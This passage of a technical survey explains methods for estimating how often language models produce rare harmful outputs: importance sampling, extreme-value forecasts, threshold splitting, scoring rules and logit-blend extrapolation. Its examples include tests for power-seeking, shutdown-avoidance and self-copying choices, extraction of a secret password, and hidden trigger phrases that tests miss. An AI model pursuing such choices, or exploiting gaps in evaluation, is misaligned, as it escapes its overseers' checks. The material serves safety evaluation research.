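Liu and colleagues also report that the average estimate from their best versions was closer to the reference value. This is weak evidence because the reference value is itself uncertain. It came from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, and its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 answers per run. For a request about illegal goods with a risk of 0.25%, the estimates varied less than half as much as estimates from direct sampling would. For two requests with risks of 2.6% and 3.8%, they varied at least as much as estimates from direct sampling would.

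### When the prompt is the rare part

Even if a developer knows the exact risk of each prompt in a set, averaging those risks estimates the deployment rate only if the prompts are a random sample of real ones. Suppose a developer measures the risk of 1,000 random prompts perfectly, and the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If every prompt has the same risk, the estimated rate is exact. If 1 in 100 prompts carries all the risk, failing 1% of the time, the relative standard error is 31%. If 1 in 10,000 prompts always fails and the rest never do, the relative standard error is 316%, and better sampling of answers doesn't reduce it.

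*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the Alignment Research Center's experiments on this last case, that of rare inputs. The models had one, two or four layers, and the rare behaviour was a particular token becoming the most probable next one. Wu and Hilton drew prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, and used about 4.3 billion runs per distribution to find the true probabilities.

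One approach searches for prompts that make the token more likely and weights them by how often they would occur. The other, which needs no example of the failure, splits the model's internal activity on each sampled prompt into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 model runs into about 4.3 billion artificial observations. Both approaches were better than direct sampling, and the first was usually more accurate than the second. Wu and Hilton still see promise in the second because a search fails when the dangerous prompts are too hard to find.

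*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of rising thresholds to estimate how often random strings of 40 tokens cause closed models to give extremely long or repetitive answers. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the answers to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 878 tokens. The program varied the prompts behind those answers to make new ones and again kept the longest tenth. It did this twice, raising the threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000, from 3,700 answers. Direct sampling of 3,700 answers would have found about one case.

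The results agreed with direct sampling in the four settings where Eshra and colleagues compared them. But using a different helper model to generate the random prompts changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold, and the researchers warn that none of the estimates describes real use. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually as the model approaches the failure. Length rises this way, but an agent may delete a database without showing any partial sign beforehand.

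| Method | What varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less safe version | Answers | Model weights and examples of the harm |
| Trained copy | Answers | Model weights and a substitute measure |
| Weighted ensemble | Answers | Ability to continue unfinished answers, and internal activity for the best results |
| Prompt search | Prompts | Model weights and the exact probability of each prompt |
| Combined internal activity | Prompts | Internal activity on sampled prompts |
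| Rising thresholds | Prompts | Only prompts and answers |

### Scoring the estimators

Which method looks best depends on how researchers score errors. A common choice is the squared relative error, which is (q/p − 1)² for an estimate q of a true probability p. An estimate that is too low can never score above 1. A method that always reported zero would therefore score 1 and, despite being useless, rank above a simple random sample of 5,000 from the invented population, which has a relative standard error of 141% and would score about 2.

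Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which penalises underestimates much more than overestimates. Yang and colleagues measured the error in orders of magnitude, |log₁₀(q/p)|, which penalises both equally.

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Itakura–Saito loss | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| A hundredth of the truth | 0.98 | 94 | 2 |
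| A tenth of the truth | 0.81 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Ten times the truth | 81 | 1.4 | 1 |
| A hundred times the truth | 9,801 | 3.6 | 2 |

Yang and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the error over repeated estimates, so that a few extreme runs don't dominate the result. This makes the comparison stable, but it can hide the fact that a kind of failure is missing. In the three-answer example, a less safe version that missed A would give estimates five times too low in almost every run and still pass a test that allows errors of up to a factor of ten.

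An infinite loss makes it impossible to average results that include a zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Their own loss is

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = q.

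The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The power α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 penalises a tenfold error equally in either direction. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting an honest estimate.

Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's tests with this loss and added a method that applies rising thresholds to the model's internal activity. The prompt searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. At α = 1.5, the new method beat the older method that combines parts of the internal activity on two of the three models and roughly tied with it on the third. At α = 2 the order reversed, because the older method tends to overestimate and a higher α penalizes underestimates more. A developer comparing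 estimators for a catastrophic behaviour should therefore decide, before seeing the results, how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

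## Anthropic's forecasts from small tests to large deployments

Importance sampling can measure the risk of a single question, but a deployed model receives far more questions than any test contains, and the riskiest of them will probably be worse than anything in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast how much worse. They measured the risk of every test question, looked at how the highest risks grew with the number of questions, and extrapolated that trend to the number of questions expected in deployment. The test doesn't need to contain any failures, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 is informative even if the model has never failed on that question.

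### From 1,000 questions to a million

The method converts each risk p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A risk of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, a risk of 1 in 10,000 has −2.22 and a risk of 50% has 0.37. If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, the method assumes that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. One question in n scores above Q(n), so S = 1/n at that point, and solving for the score gives

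Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.)

Suppose the highest risk in a test of 1,000 questions is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. To keep the arithmetic short, we draw the line through only these two points, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For a million questions, Q is −1.00, which converts back to a risk of 6.5%.

The risk rises from 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 question to 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 question, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent by a third of its remaining size.

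| Questions | Highest risk as a power of ten | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19 | 6.5% |

### Why the line might be straight

The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the highest draw stays below x with probability exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β). When x is large, ε is tiny, so the chance of exceeding x, 1 − exp(−ε), is nearly ε. The logarithm of that chance is therefore approximately −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

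The theory doesn't establish that a language model's risks belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues support that choice by analogy with training, which is also a kind of optimisation, like picking the riskiest of n questions. A model's training loss falls as a power of the effort spent on training. Even within the Gumbel family, the line can curve visibly at realistic test sizes, as it does when the scores follow a normal distribution. The main evidence for the method is therefore the accuracy of its forecasts.

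### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse experiments, a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, the risk was the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling answers from the model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both, all long superseded. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions.

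Another set of experiments tested for misaligned choices by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer).

For comparison, the researchers also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −ln p log-normal. In this fit, ordinary questions determine the shape of the tail. The paper gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows them as factors.

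| Forecast | Straight tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of the harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of questions with a high risk of a harmful keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of the harmful sentence in at least one answer | 19 | 330 |
| Highest risk of a misaligned choice | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Share of system prompts that usually produce a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,500 |

The straight tail was clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 47, was still large because a minority of forecasts were very bad. In the same experiments, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a more favourable figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000.

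Underestimates are the dangerous forecasting errors. The straight-tail fit underestimated the value for the harmful sentence 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. For misaligned choices, the straight-tail fit gave underestimates 24% of the time and the log-normal fit about 90%.

A smaller experiment, with deployments of at most 10,000 questions, came closer to real misuse. The researchers drew 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each question and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. The forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the highest risk in the test would never rise.

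Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the method tends to forecast too high when the tail is straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,000 score, but on average the highest score is rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too fast. By their formula, forecasts from 1,000 questions to a million would on average match the highest score expected among 9.6 million questions. If the true one-in-a-million risk in our example were 6.5%, the average forecast score would correspond to a risk of 19%.

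Assigning the ranks differently can remove this bias but not the scatter that comes from using only ten scores. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the scatter for forecasts from a test of 44 prompts to a deployment of 891. Even with a perfectly straight tail, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the number of deployment prompts by a factor of 25.

### The riskiest question and the average answer

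None of these forecasts is the average failure rate. The example shows how far apart the quantities can be. If its line held at every scale and the model gave one answer to each of a million questions, the results would be:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest question | 6.5% |
| Share of questions with a risk above 50% | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| Average failure rate per answer | 1.3 in a million |
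| Chance of at least one failure | 74% |

Small risks add up over a million answers, so at least one failure is likely even though no single question is likely to cause one. Jones and colleagues found the same in their experiments.

The highest risk also can't be converted into an average without knowing the rest of the distribution. With an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the riskiest question could fail 100% of the time if a few questions cause all the failures, or 0.01% of the time if every question is equally risky.

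Estimating the average from the test questions alone would not work well here either. In the example, questions rarer than 1 in 1,000 contribute about 91% of the average. A test of 1,000 questions would usually contain few or none of these, so its average would usually be far too low. Nearly all of a better estimate would have to come from the extended line.

### A trigger that the test never contains

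The method assumes that the test and deployment questions come from the same distribution and that the test contains the kinds of question that cause the highest risks. Suppose that one question in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. If such questions make up a share s of both the test and the deployment, the chance that a test of m questions misses them and a deployment of N questions contains at least one is

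(1 − s)^m × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

For 1,000 test questions and a million in deployment, this is 99%. The ten highest test scores and the fitted line would be the same as before. The forecast would still be 6.5%, but the real highest risk would be 100%. The average failure rate would be about 11 in a million instead of 1.3.

Fitting more scores or using a more flexible curve can correct for a tail that bends, but neither would help here, because the test lacks the kind of question that triggers the behaviour. By the rule of three, a test would need about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of including one.

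In its summary, Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The analogy also shows the method's weakness, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings from above that layer don't reveal it.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues barely test these assumptions. For each topic, one model wrote all the questions from the same instructions, and the researchers then randomly split them into test and deployment sets. Both therefore came from the same distribution, and a separate kind of failure was unlikely.

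Schwarzer and Niekum tried a harder case, in which the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that an optimiser had tuned to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts included none of these about 87% of the time, and the forecasts were then usually too low. They also used real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. This forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. In one case, picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

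Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on the particular test set, which may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They suggest modelling whether it is large enough, adding uncertainty estimates and checking how well each of the three families fits. The forecasts assume that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past use or a small beta test will supply representative questions, but concede that attackers may adapt and that people may use a new model differently. They also point out that an optimiser searching for failures can miss real ones and find others too rare to matter.

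Anthropic's most practical suggestion is to keep updating the forecast during deployment. This would help with gradual changes but is less reassuring for a trigger, because by the time the developer has monitored 300,000 questions, the model will already have failed about three times.

A developer who can put an upper limit on how much deployment differs from the test can adjust the forecast to account for it. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if questions above every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can compensate by forecasting for ten times as many questions. In the example, this raises the forecast from 6.5% to 16%. They also prove that two sets of questions can have almost identical distributions of scores and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their highest risks, so overall similarity is not enough.

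Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest risks follow the forecast. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password test. A gentler version, which changed the model very little, reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But the training needs samples of the rare prompts, so it can't be expected to fix a trigger that nobody has sampled.

### Forecasts without a fitted line

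Angell and colleagues used their estimates of per-question risk to predict the worst case on unseen questions. If F(τ) is the share of test questions with a risk of at most τ, the chance that n new questions include one with a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of the test questions have a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new questions will include at least one with a risk that high.

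Angell and colleagues tested this on their paraphrases of harmful requests, using a random 30% as the test set and the rest as the deployment. The predictions were close to the real results, but this was a fairly easy test, because the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and a random split puts paraphrases of almost every request in both. They also say that their estimates can predict average harm, but they report results only for the worst case.

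This approach doesn't need a straight tail, but it can't forecast a risk higher than the highest one in the test. Above that level F(τ) is 1, so the predicted chance is zero for any number of new questions.

### Extending a trend across blended models

A method from May 2026, logit-path extrapolation, keeps the questions fixed and extends a trend across models instead. It uses a safe model and a less safe version of it. Before each token, a program blends the logarithms of the two models' probabilities:

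ln p = (1 − w) × ln p_safe + w × ln p_unsafe + a constant.

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The developer measures the failure rate at several values of w where failures are common and plots its logarithm against w. The developer then extends a straight line through these points to w = 0, the safe model. If the rates are 10%, 1% and 0.1% at w = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the extrapolated rate at w = 0 is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

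*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* tries a version of this on Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The researchers extended the blend of the fine-tuned and original models past the original until insecure answers became common. A line through four such blends gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both models, using 87 times fewer answers. They attribute part of this accuracy to luck, because the line failed at slightly stronger blends.

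Their own method, ALE, needs labels from only one blend. For each failing answer, it calculates how quickly the answer's log probability rises as the blend gets stronger. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the average of these slopes over the sampled failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate. If 12% of answers fail at a strength of 4.5 and the slope is 2, the estimated failure rate for the original model, at strength zero, is 0.12 × e^(−9), or about 1.5 in 100,000.

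With 1,024 labelled answers per blend, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used short pieces of code from versions of one small model. The method assumes that the log of the failure rate falls in a straight line throughout. The line actually flattens near the point where most answers fail, which makes the estimate for the safer model too high. One estimate was five times too high.

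Like importance sampling, a blend can miss a kind of failure. In the earlier three-answer example, if the less safe version almost never gave harmful answer A, the line would follow only B and the estimate would again be five times too low.

The trend sometimes holds despite such gaps. On two tasks, the directly counted failures and the failures from the blend had no programs in common, yet ALE's estimates were 1.31 and 0.86 times the direct counts. Reweighting the same answers by importance sampling gave estimates 0.013 and 11 times the direct counts. But for a slightly later version of the model on the second task, where 12% of the failures had a matching program, ALE's estimate was too low by a factor of about eight.

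Blending doesn't change the questions either, so if none of them contains the trigger phrase, no blend will reveal that failure, even if the line is straight.
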